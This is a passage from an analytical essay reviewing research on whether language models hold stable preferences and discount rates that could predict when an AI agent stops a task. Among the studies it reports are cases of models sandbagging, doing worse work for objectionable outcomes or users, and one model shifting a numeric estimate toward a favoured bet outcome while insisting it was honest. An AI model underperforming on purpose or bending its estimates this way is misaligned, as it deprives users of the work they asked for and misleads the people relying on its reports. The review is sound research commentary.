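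With the severity held fixed, changing the wording moved one model's rate of acting by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models moved by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Consistency in one scenario didn't carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for coherence on the leak and 0.21 on a scenario about explaining a financial company's data policy, where 1 is fully coherent. But when the researchers averaged over the wordings, the models responded sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the rate of acting rose steadily, fell steadily or stayed about the same as the severity increased.

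These results don't necessarily contradict the robustness checks on GPT-4o, because the two studies tested different decisions. Mazeika and colleagues correlated utilities across a list that included both a free kayak and a devastating asteroid impact. Rewording could reverse many close choices on such a list while leaving the correlation high. Libert and colleagues built their scenarios so that both actions were defensible, which makes close choices likely. A stopping decision is also a close choice, since an agent at its threshold is indifferent between the two tasks.

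### From a ranking to a ratio

The nearest thing to a measurement of η comes from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients and asked each to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, they asked how likely the illness was. They used the probabilities and decisions to estimate how bad each model treated a missed illness as being relative to a false alarm. This ratio works like η. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

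The estimated costs accounted for between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model. This is moderate coherence, and the figures may overstate it, because some models deferred almost every time and a constant answer is easy to fit. The costs that the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60% of decisions.

When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the decisions became more consistent, and the fitted costs accounted for 85% to 100% of them. But the costs also changed, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. Expected utility theory treats beliefs and payoffs as separate, but here a prompt meant to supply a belief changed the apparent payoffs too. So if the battery company told its agent the current value of p, that might also change the agent's η. Stating the desired costs in the prompt usually moved the ratios in the right direction, but often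 by too much or too little, and sometimes moved them the wrong way.

Asking a model for amounts of money doesn't solve the problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. A model that values one flight at 300 dollars and another at 400 should also say that the person would be indifferent between them if the second cost 100 dollars more. The two kinds of answer persistently disagreed, by more than chance variation could explain. The results show that a model can produce dollar figures that no single set of values explains, though they don't show what the models themselves value, because the models were judging someone else's preferences.

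### How stable η would have to be

Most of these findings can be true together. A model can rank a fixed list well, misjudge small variations on it, and reverse a close choice when someone rewords the question. The main disagreement is over whether preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. This remains unresolved because the evidence for improvement depends partly on which models researchers include, and the evidence against it comes mainly from one model family.

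An estimate of the agent's η within a factor of two is good enough for setting Guo's deadline, as long as η is above the company's own value of 0.5, below which the bias reverses. Suppose the company believes that the agent's η is 2 and sets the deadline at 2.02 months, as in the earlier example. If η is actually 1, the best deadline is 2.80 months, and if it is 4, the best is 1.73. In either case, the company loses only about 1% of its expected gain over the safe task by keeping the deadline at 2.02 months. With no deadline, it loses about 6% when η is 2.

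Inferring the agent's starting probability from its behavior requires a more precise estimate of η. Stopping after 1.70 months implied that the agent started at 20%, but the same stopping time would imply 33% if its η were 1 and 11% if its η were 4.

The hardest requirement to meet is that η stay the same during the project. An agent's prompt changes as its notes and test results accumulate, even if the project's prospects stay the same. Suppose the agent starts at 50% and its η is equally likely to be 1 or 4 each time it reconsiders. With an η of 1 it would stop after 2.40 months, and with an η of 4 after 3.78. After 2.40 months, every reconsideration has an even chance of ending the project. An agent that reconsiders daily would probably stop within a couple of days, while one that reconsiders monthly could easily continue for another month. The stopping time would then depend on how often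 the scaffold prompts the agent to reconsider, which Guo's model doesn't account for.

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability they found. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording distorts, and the company could then recover a usable η by averaging over many wordings. Or there may be no policy apart from the wording, so that any estimate applies only to the prompts that produced it. Either way, the company can estimate η inside the scaffold it will use and state p in the same format every time, since the models in the medical study were most consistent when they were given a probability. It would have to estimate η again whenever the developer retrained the model. In *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), copies of one model that differed only in the text they had been given about the motives of AI users sent different amounts of money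 to strangers in a trust game.

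## Whether preferences change how hard a model works

An estimate of η predicts when an agent will stop only if the values it is based on also determine how the agent acts on the job, as they do in Guo's model. There, halving the value that the battery company's agent places on a success would lower the agent's η from 2 to 0.5, the same as the company's, and shorten its stopping time from 3.09 months to 1.70.

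Economists usually describe this response as a choice of effort. Suppose an agent that makes effort e succeeds with probability P(e), bears a cost c(e), and gets an outcome worth v if it succeeds. It chooses the e that maximizes

P(e)v − c(e)

A higher v makes more effort worthwhile, provided that the agent would otherwise prefer to exert less and that effort improves its chances. A ranking of outcomes is therefore an incentive only if offering a higher-ranked outcome changes what the agent does. If a better offer changes nothing, the agent may not act on its ranking. It may also have no preference for less effort, and so already be doing its best. Or more effort may not help with the task, or the agent may doubt that the outcome will follow.

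### Offering models outcomes they rank highly

Zhou and Ackerman designed the writing competition described earlier to separate these possibilities. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model had rankings for saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome a sponsor would fund if the text won, such as saving 60 giant pandas. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

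Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the higher-ranked outcome. The judges tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs. The overall win rate of 51.2% excludes these ties, so the promised outcome made less difference than that figure suggests.

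The same judges could detect other differences between prompts, as the table shows.

| Text written for | Competed with text written for | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A high-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| A prompt asking for maximum effort | The same prompt without the request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
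| A prompt calling the model "world-class" | A prompt calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome | No particular outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort comparison, both prompts promised care at a children's hospital, and one also told the model to use the maximum care and effort available to it. This request reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed measures that don't depend on the judges' taste, such as length. The request added 17 words per essay and 66 per incident report, while promising a higher-ranked outcome added 0.3 and 1.6 words, respectively.

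The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could recognize improvement. At the top of its interval, the advantage of a preferred outcome is 3.6 points above chance, compared with almost 27 for a direct request. Ranking the two outcomes further apart didn't reliably increase the advantage, and models did no better work when offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people than in a competition with nothing at stake. Turning on reasoning for the essays made no difference either.

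The request for effort works by specifying what kind of text the user wants, which a model trained to follow instructions then supplies. The "world-class" label probably works similarly, by indicating the standard the text should meet. Neither is an incentive, because neither changes what the model gets if it wins.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences do influence other kinds of behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured how five leading models ranked 72 organizations and then tested the models in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two organizations to donate to, the model's advice closely followed its own ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often when the choice involved organizations they ranked low.

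To test performance, Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular organization. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the organization higher, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

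The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, including web research and cybersecurity challenges. They warn that this test could have missed a small effect because it used only 10 organizations per model and five attempts at each combination of task and organization. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results provide little evidence about how a model behaves when it considers the consequences of succeeding.

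Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between advice and performance. Training models to be helpful may have created a pressure to do well that overrides weaker preferences. Those preferences could then reappear when it is unclear what would be helpful. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that produce a consistent ranking but have little to do with goals. The difference matters to the battery company because preferences that training only suppresses could influence a judgment call, such as when to stop, even though they don't change the quality of the lab work.

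### Retrying a payment that never goes through

An exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring when models stop working. The researchers gave models a bitcoin wallet and asked them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times each model tried before giving up. They ran the task 50 times for each recipient, excluded refusals, and ended any run that reached 300 turns. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay an animal charity, waiting longer between attempts, then told the user that the network was congested and asked whether to keep trying.

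All three models persisted longer for some recipients than for others. The researchers separately asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it would like a small donation to go to each recipient. The average number of attempts correlated with these ratings at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A correlation across recipients shows that liking and persistence tend to rise together. If the two were unrelated, a sample of about 16 recipients would still produce a correlation at least as strong as Gemini's 0.42 roughly one time in ten, and one at least as strong as Claude's 0.62 roughly one time in a hundred. The evidence is therefore fairly good for Claude and weak for Gemini.

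The correlation doesn't measure how much persistence changes. In the reading test, the model whose accuracy varied by only 0.6 points had a correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and preference, slightly stronger than Claude's here. Small differences can follow a preference ranking very closely if the researchers average over enough attempts.

The correlation also does not establish that liking a recipient causes a model to try harder, because recipients differ in many other ways. GPT-5.5 refused outright to pay the Chinese Communist Party in 16 of 50 runs. The analysis excludes those runs, but in the other 34 the same caution could have made the model hand the problem back to the user sooner. Caution about a recipient could therefore reduce both the number of attempts and the reported liking, even if liking has no effect on effort.

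When the researchers let the models choose whom to pay, Claude and Gemini made more attempts than they did for any assigned recipient, even the same ones they chose, so the recipient's value can't explain the difference. In 68% of these runs, Gemini kept trying until the researchers cut it off, after about 149 attempts. GPT-5.5 didn't show this effect. In Guo's model, an agent that expects the same payoff from the same outcome works equally long no matter how it got the task. If an AI model persists longer because it made the choice itself, either it gets an extra payoff from choosing or the effect needs another explanation.

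### Promising a bonus and supplying more computing power

The company might promise the agent a bonus, a more familiar incentive. Su tested this in the 240 runs mentioned earlier, using four kinds of task: finding a meeting time, answering questions from a table, answering questions from several documents, and ordering the steps of a plan. Half of the prompts were neutral, while the other half described a competition and told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Su ran each of the 60 tasks four times, combining each type of prompt with each of two ways of allocating resources.

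With ordinary resources, the model completed 54 of the 60 tasks under the neutral prompt and 52 under the bonus prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). The test could have detected only a large effect, because nearly all of the failures came from the 15 scheduling tasks. Su acknowledges that nobody can pay a language model, so the bonus existed only as words in the prompt.

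With more resources, success on the scheduling tasks rose to 100% under both prompts, but Su's policy changed several things at once. It moved the more valuable tasks, including all the scheduling ones, from a small DeepSeek model to a larger Kimi model. It also raised the reasoning limit from 1,200 to 3,000 tokens, added a check of the answers, and allowed one more attempt with feedback after a failure.

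The small model completed 60% of the scheduling tasks under the neutral prompt. If its attempts are independent, the second attempt alone would raise that to 84%, without the model trying any harder. A different model did the scheduling under the generous policy, so the improvement can't be a change in the original model's behavior.

Su's policy also assigned the resources according to the task's value before the work began, so the agent's performance couldn't affect them. By Su's definition, a real incentive has to depend on verified results. To test whether the agent responds to one, the company could promise extra computing power on later tasks in return for verified success on earlier ones, and measure performance on the earlier tasks, where the agent's resources haven't changed. Any improvement there would have to come from the promise. A company that only wants its meetings scheduled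 correctly can skip this test and buy the larger model, which cost 4.8 times as much per task in Su's experiment.

### Following a payoff written in the prompt

Models look much more like the agents of economic theory when they play a game whose payoffs the prompt spells out. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant gave a model a choice between answering an easy question, worth 0.35 points, and paying a cost k to uncover a hidden hazard in its partner's task. Uncovering the hazard guaranteed that the team would win a prize worth 1 point, of which the model received a share α. The model therefore gained by paying whenever

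α > 0.35 + k

If uncovering the hazard cost 0.10, for example, the model needed more than 45% of the prize to come out ahead.

Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when it would have lost 0.05 points, paid 69% of the time when it would have broken even, and always paid when it would have gained 0.05 points. Across nine costs, the share at which it switched differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

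The models respond precisely to incentives, but this doesn't establish that they have payoffs of their own, which they would bring to the task rather than take from the prompt. A model that follows a payoff stated in the prompt would follow a different one if the prompt stated it. Comparing α with 0.35 + k is arithmetic, and a model can act on the result as it would follow any other instruction.

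If models reliably followed the payoff stated in the prompt, the battery company would hardly have a delegation problem. It could write its own values for a breakthrough and for the safe task into the prompt, and the agent would stop when the company wanted. Trouble would come from values the agent keeps despite the prompt, so cases where models depart from the stated payoff are more informative than cases where they follow it.

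Some models often chose the option that earned them fewer points. In decisions where paying to uncover the hazard lost the model points, Claude Fable 5 paid 97.9% of the time and Opus 4.8 paid 46.3% of the time. Both had correctly worked out which choice earned more points. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the partner. Opus paid only 14.8% of the time when the loss was 0.05, so it must have paid more often when the loss was larger. An agent weighing its own points against its partner's safety should do the reverse.

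These models may value their partner's safety in some sense, but if that value were an economic payoff, they would stop giving up points for it once the cost were high enough. Fable gave up points about equally often at every cost in this experiment. In a fuller version of the same game, where other copies of the model played the partner instead of a script, Fable uncovered the hazard 55.6% of the time when it was free and only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15. No single exchange rate between points and safety describes both results.

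The payoff that a model pursues can also depend on how the prompt describes the situation. A Federal Reserve paper that Palmer (2025) co-wrote found that most models favor an equal split when dividing money between themselves and someone else, but hiding the social context shifts them toward taking more. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to models' answers with the models' choices in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The fitted preferences most consistently failed to predict the money the model itself would receive, which is the quantity an incentive contract would normally use.

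### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict partly because Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of finished work, while Betley and colleagues counted how often a model tried again. A writing prompt makes the aim clear, since the user wants the best possible essay whoever benefits from it. A request to send money doesn't specify when to give up after repeated failures, so the model decides. Donation advice leaves even more to the model, and the model's preferences strongly influenced that advice.

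Estimates also leave room for judgment. In another experiment in *Value Leakage*, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised its figure down in steps to 36 million, while insisting that its estimate was honest. The battery company's agent must estimate the chance that the additives are good and decide when that chance is too low. A preference about the outcome could influence both judgments in this way, even if the agent's lab work is equally careful whatever the outcome.

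The two experiments also had no models in common. Betley and colleagues used the leading models of the time, which Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford. More capable models may act on their preferences more. But Slama and colleagues also tested leading models, and the models' performance barely changed, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ceiling effects explain some of the null results, but not the main one. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment with Zhou, Ackerman reports that even the strongest plea for effort didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Models apparently do their best on these tests by default, so a preferred outcome couldn't have raised their scores either. The same problem may affect the reading questions, and it certainly affects most of Su's tasks. The writing tasks did leave room for improvement, because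 the request for effort produced better results than the comparison prompt, but the preferred outcomes did not.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five older models, including GPT-4o. Telling the models that a task was meaningless or too hard for them reliably made their work worse, while encouragement, threats and promises had mixed effects. Promising the models $1,000 made them more likely to choose a task but didn't consistently improve their work on it. The models also performed better on tasks for which they reported more motivation, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. Ackerman responds that a model reporting its motivation may instead be predicting how well it will do. Comparing different tasks can't rule this out, so Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

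The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. When a commenter on Ackerman's post raised this objection, Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work under the same competition framing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The second point is stronger, because a model can react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone will build them, just as it might refuse to write about them in fiction. The harmful prompts therefore show that the models noticed the outcome, but not that they expected it to happen. The bitcoin task required the model to believe much less, because the payment was the task itself rather than a distant result of winning a competition.

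Moral cues explain much of the remaining evidence that outcomes affect how hard models work. In the competition, preferred outcomes had a clear advantage only in the comparisons with the largest gaps in ranking, where they won 57.3%. Ackerman traced this advantage to political policies. Compared with prompts that named no outcome, the models did worse work for policies they ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion, but no better work for policies they ranked high. A forum post, *model organisms of sandbagging in the wild*, describes a similar effect in ordinary questions. A model gave less detailed advice about antidepressants when the user blamed stress on a planned bank robbery instead of an exam.

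These reactions resemble partial refusals more than incentives. They make a model's work worse when it encounters something objectionable, but an incentive should also improve the work when the model encounters something attractive, and improve it more as the attraction grows. The reactions are also of little use to a battery company, because whether a breakthrough is worth 5 million or 10 million dollars isn't a moral question, and a model's aversion to bioweapons doesn't predict how long it will keep testing additives.

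Persistence is therefore where a graded response to payoffs is still most plausible, but the evidence for it compares recipients that differ in many ways at once. A better experiment would keep the recipient the same and vary only how much money it receives, for example by promising that a donor will match the payment. It would also need to hold the chance of success constant, since retrying makes more sense when the network seems about to recover. In the battery example, halving the value of a success shortened the agent's work by 45%. If removing the match reduced a model's retries by a similar amount, the company could estimate η from the model's decision to stop. If retries stayed the same, the company could not use a ranking of outcomes to predict when the agent will stop.

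## Whether a discount rate can be measured in a language model

Even if a model's persistence followed its payoffs, the company couldn't infer η from when the agent stops alone. In Guo's model, the stopping time also depends on the discount rate, so the company has to know one of the two numbers to work out the other.

### Constant and falling discount rates

Guo's players discount exponentially, which means that a payoff A that is D days away is worth A × e^(−rD) now. Psychologists often describe people with a hyperbolic formula instead:

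A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose one person discounts exponentially at 1% a day and another discounts hyperbolically with a k of 0.013 a day. Each can take $100 or wait 30 days longer for $120. The table shows what each sum is worth to each person today.

| Choice | Exponential, r = 0.01 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 now or $120 in 30 days | $100 or $88.90, so takes the $100 | $100 or $86.33, so takes the $100 |
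| $100 in 365 days or $120 in 395 days | $2.60 or $2.31, so takes the $100 | $17.41 or $19.56, so takes the $120 |

For the exponential discounter, the extra year shrinks both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. For the hyperbolic discounter, a 30-day wait matters a lot if it starts today and much less if it starts in a year.

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) states the exponential discounter's consistency as a postulate called stationarity. If two plans have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which plan the person prefers. A constant discount rate requires stationarity, and also that the value of one period not depend on what happens in the others.

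Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that a person who violates stationarity can end up abandoning their own plans. The hyperbolic discounter in the table plans today to wait for the $120. A year later the $100 is available immediately, as in the first row, so the same person takes it. Someone who foresees this can either commit in advance or settle for a plan they will actually follow.

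Testing additives costs money now and brings benefits later, so an agent with hyperbolic preferences could plan in January to test until April, but then quit in March. Guo's agent never does this, because its stopping threshold is the same whether the agent calculates it at the start or on the day it stops.

### One stopping time fits many agents

In the running example, good additives succeed once a month on average, the agent starts at a probability of one half, and it stops after 3.09 months. Guo's stopping formula then reduces to 3.09 = ln[(1 + r)η/r]. Since e^3.09 is about 22, every agent that satisfies

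η = 22r / (1 + r)

stops at the same time. The agent used so far, with an r of 0.1 a month and an η of 2, is one of them. An agent with an r of 0.05 and an η of 1.05 is another, and so is a very impatient agent with an r of 1 and an η of 11. Even an agent with the company's own η of 0.5 stops at 3.09 months if its r is 0.023, simply because it is more patient.

Watching these agents on other projects of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart, even if those projects had better or worse prospects at the start. All four agents have the same threshold, 4.3%, so they would always stop at the same time.

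Econometricians have the same problem when they study how people make decisions over time. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it is delayed by one period. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from Magnac and Thesmar's (2002) result that, for any discount factor from zero up to one, some set of payoffs fits the observed choices perfectly. Researchers therefore often assume a plausible factor, such as 0.95. Because every factor fits, the choices also can't show that the person discounts at a constant rate.

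A change that affects future payoffs but leaves current ones alone can help distinguish between discount factors that fit the same choices equally well. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. For a student buying a textbook, the expected resale price can change without affecting how useful the book is this term. Abbring and Daljord proved that one exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a short list of values, though not always to a single one, except in problems about when to stop, where it leaves only one. Both results depend on knowing how the random part of people's choices is distributed. Language models fit that assumption badly, partly because of their position bias.

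Discounting is harder to measure in an agent biased toward the present because it has two discount factors, one for any delay and one for each period of delay. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

The battery company could create an exclusion restriction by announcing that the lab will go back to the safe task after six months, even if the additives have succeeded by then. This removes only the successes that would have come after the sixth month, so a patient agent loses the most. It doesn't change what a month of testing costs or what a success is worth now. The table shows when each agent would stop, and what would happen if the company instead halved the value of a success.

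| r per month | η | Normal conditions | Testing must end at six months | A success is worth half as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.023 | 0.5 | 3.09 months | 1.04 months | Never starts |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 3.09 months | 1.64 months | Never starts |
| 0.1 | 2 | 3.09 months | 2.13 months | 1.70 months |
| 1 | 11 | 3.09 months | 3.06 months | 2.30 months |

Halving the value of a success also separates most of these agents, but the company would have to know that the value had really halved for the agent. Using the end date doesn't require this. But the most impatient agent barely reacts to the end date, so it looks much like a program that always quits after 3.09 months. Only the change in value can separate those two, because the agent would react to it while the program would still quit after 3.09 months.

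### Asking models about money

Nobody seems to have run a test like this on a language model. Researchers have instead asked models to choose between sums of money at different dates, which avoids the identification problem by assuming that $200 is worth exactly twice as much as $100. If the second hundred dollars is worth less to a model than the first, the model will look more impatient under this assumption than it is.

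In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists had developed to compare heroin users with other people. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and the researchers scored it by finding the discount rate, k, that agrees with the most answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a k of 0.0025 per day. The larger Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini all had 0.0016, while people in the original study's control group had 0.013. The models therefore looked five to eight times as patient as people. The scoring method can return only a limited set of values, so it isn't surprising that three models had exactly the same k.

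The researchers then measured the Qwen models a different way. For each of the 27 items, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model switched from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B now looked less patient than people. The next table converts each estimate of k into the sum in 30 days that would be worth as much as $100 today.

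| Estimate | k per day | Worth $100 today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $107.50 |
| Human control group, questionnaire | 0.013 | $139 |
| Qwen3-4B, switching points, median | 0.018 | $154 |
| Qwen3-4B, switching points, mean | 0.076 | $328 |

The mean is 30 times the questionnaire's estimate for the same model in the same role. The implied k also varied greatly from one item to the next, reaching 0.66 at some switching points.

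Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made it refuse to wait in many more cases. It switched on 10 of the 27 items, down from 26. On one item it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. When the same item offered a smaller delayed amount, it had cited inflation as a reason not to wait. Its mean k nevertheless fell from 0.076 to 0.043, because the average leaves out every item on which the model never switched. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which switched on 12 items, up from 8.

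Rios-Sialer and colleagues also criticize the models because a difference of one dollar could reverse a decision. In one case, Qwen3-4B turned down $924 in 160 days but accepted $925. This reversal is weak evidence of incoherence, since any agent with an exact threshold must switch at some dollar amount. It is more troubling that the model's written reasoning favored taking the money now in both cases, so that reasoning doesn't explain the switch.

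*Sparks of Rationality* includes a more basic test of whether a model discounts at all. The researchers varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and estimated how each affected the chance of choosing the later sum. If a model discounts the future, a longer delay should require a larger premium. Most of the models didn't show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on, longer delays required a smaller premium, even though the same model nearly always picked the gamble with the higher average payoff. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required a larger premium for longer delays with reasoning on or off, but the size of the increase differed between the two settings.

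These choices could also have tested stationarity, because some of them offered one sum in two weeks and another in four. The fitted curves instead assume stationarity, because they use only the gap between the two dates. They treat a choice between today and two weeks from now the same as one between four and six weeks from now.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between earlier and later payments of a few cents, and asked where they would first switch to waiting. The researchers used the answers to calculate discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. A factor of 0.95 means that 19 cents at the earlier date is worth as much as 20 cents at the later one.

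The researchers then added a line to the prompt telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. In two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, this line moved the discount factor across most of the available range. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to identical questions varied widely. A constant answer could come from a stable discount rate, but if it doesn't change even after an explicit instruction about the future, the model may simply default to one number between one and eight.

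### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. In most prompts, they told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period. If that period is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so an agent should take it however patient it is. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply a deadline, and a model that can't apply one can hardly have a meaningful discount rate.

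Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B and the main subject of the study, took the ten-year option about half the time because, for these periods, it usually picked whichever option came first. It chose the same option in both orders in at most 6% of the pairs. The leading commercial models did far better, and several chose correctly every time.

The researchers give the Claude models less credit than their scores suggest, because the models appeared to follow a crude rule of taking the early money for any period under ten years and the late money for any period of ten years or more. But that rule is correct when the late money arrives in exactly ten years. To find out whether a model is working out which payments can arrive within the period, the researchers would have to move the late payment, to seven years for example, and see whether the model's switch from early to late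 money moves with it. The criticism is stronger for the smaller Claude models, which chose by the order of the options when the period was 20 or 50 years.

The prompts that stated no period come closer to measuring patience. Offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, GPT-5.4 chose the larger sum 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000, and always when it was $300,000 or more. An exponential discounter would be indifferent between $20,000 and $100,000 at a rate of about 17% a year, and between $20,000 and $300,000 at about 29%. GPT-5.4's answers fit a rate of around 17%, with some noise. This is the most orderly result in the study, though it rests on only three sums. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked similarly moderate on average, choosing the long option 55% of the time, but the average means little because it chose that option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when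 it was listed first.

### Changing a model's patience from the inside

If a model has something like a time preference, researchers might be able to find it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In a technique called steering, they can calculate the average difference between the activations for short-term and long-term answers, then add that difference to the activations while the model works on something else.

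Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 toward long-term or short-term answers. At the strongest setting that kept the text coherent, steering made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one 3.4 times as high. The model's free-form advice also became more strategic when it was steered toward the long term and more focused on urgent steps when it was steered toward the short term. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the advice, and the researchers didn't check its ratings against human ones. They tested steering on only this one small model and leave open whether it would work over many turns, as an agent's task would require.

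A larger model gave more precise results. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, told Qwen3-32B that a user could take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years, and asked which the user should choose. They calculated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model recommended waiting. Averaged over the delays, the figure was 2.67 without steering, 8.34 with steering toward the short term and 1.12 with steering toward the long term. Adding a random direction of the same size had much smaller effects, which didn't consistently go either way.

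The steering evidently changed the advice, but it did more than change a constant discount rate. If only the rate had changed, the ratio between the amounts the two steered versions required would have grown exponentially with the delay. At five years, the version steered toward the short term required less than 100 times as much as the other, so the ratio should have been less than 1.3 at 90 days or less. Yet the median ratio over the 12 delays was 4.9, and seven of those delays were 90 days or shorter, so the ratio must have been at least 4.9 for one or more of them. Steering may have added a premium for having the money now, or made "take it now" a more likely answer at any delay.

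Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the direction they found may represent a whole style of answering. Their finding that a moderate push toward the long term also improved the model's travel itineraries supports this interpretation, because the itineraries don't involve any choice between money now and money later. They didn't compare steering with simply telling the model to think long-term, which might have worked just as well.

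### Whose patience the tests measure

The prompts in these studies asked for different things, and in most of them the answer isn't about the model's own patience.

| Test | What the prompt asked for | What the answer mainly reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire and switching points (Rios-Sialer and colleagues) | The choices of a 35-year-old with a stable job, for the Qwen models | How the model imitates a person |
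| List of eight choices (Mazyaki and colleagues) | Choices in a role, such as a finance minister or a disaster victim | Imitation and response to instructions |
| Steering of Qwen3-32B (Mráz and Shenk) | Advice to a user with an offer | What the model considers good advice |
| Delay and premium (*Sparks of Rationality*) | A choice between two sums, with no role | Whether the model trades money against time consistently |

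A good adviser compares an offer with the interest the user could earn elsewhere, or with the interest the user pays on a loan. The adviser's own patience shouldn't matter, and a very impatient adviser could give the same advice as a patient one.

Imitation is no better as evidence. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user in treatment, its k on the questionnaire rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041. Real heroin users had about twice the k of the control group, so the change was in the right direction and roughly the right size. But Qwen3-8B, when it reasoned in the same role, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 items. It even preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. That answer follows a story about recovery from addiction, and no positive discount rate can explain preferring to receive the same sum later.

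Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that the models that understood the instructions about time also see themselves as future-oriented, because these models chose patiently when told to act as an AI. But "AI" was one of the assigned roles, and the models may have been playing it just as they played the role of finance minister.

No test gave the model a stake in the outcome. The model received no money and didn't wait for any, since it answered within seconds and the conversation ended. Its answers about $120 in 30 days can therefore be consistent even if no future payoff matters to it.

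These tests could still be useful to the battery company if the agent decides when to stop by considering what a sensible project manager would do. Its choices would then reflect the patience it attributes to project managers. In that case, the company might do better to state a discount rate in the prompt than to look for one in the model. It would then have to check that the agent applies the stated rate when deciding whether to continue.

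### What a convincing test would vary

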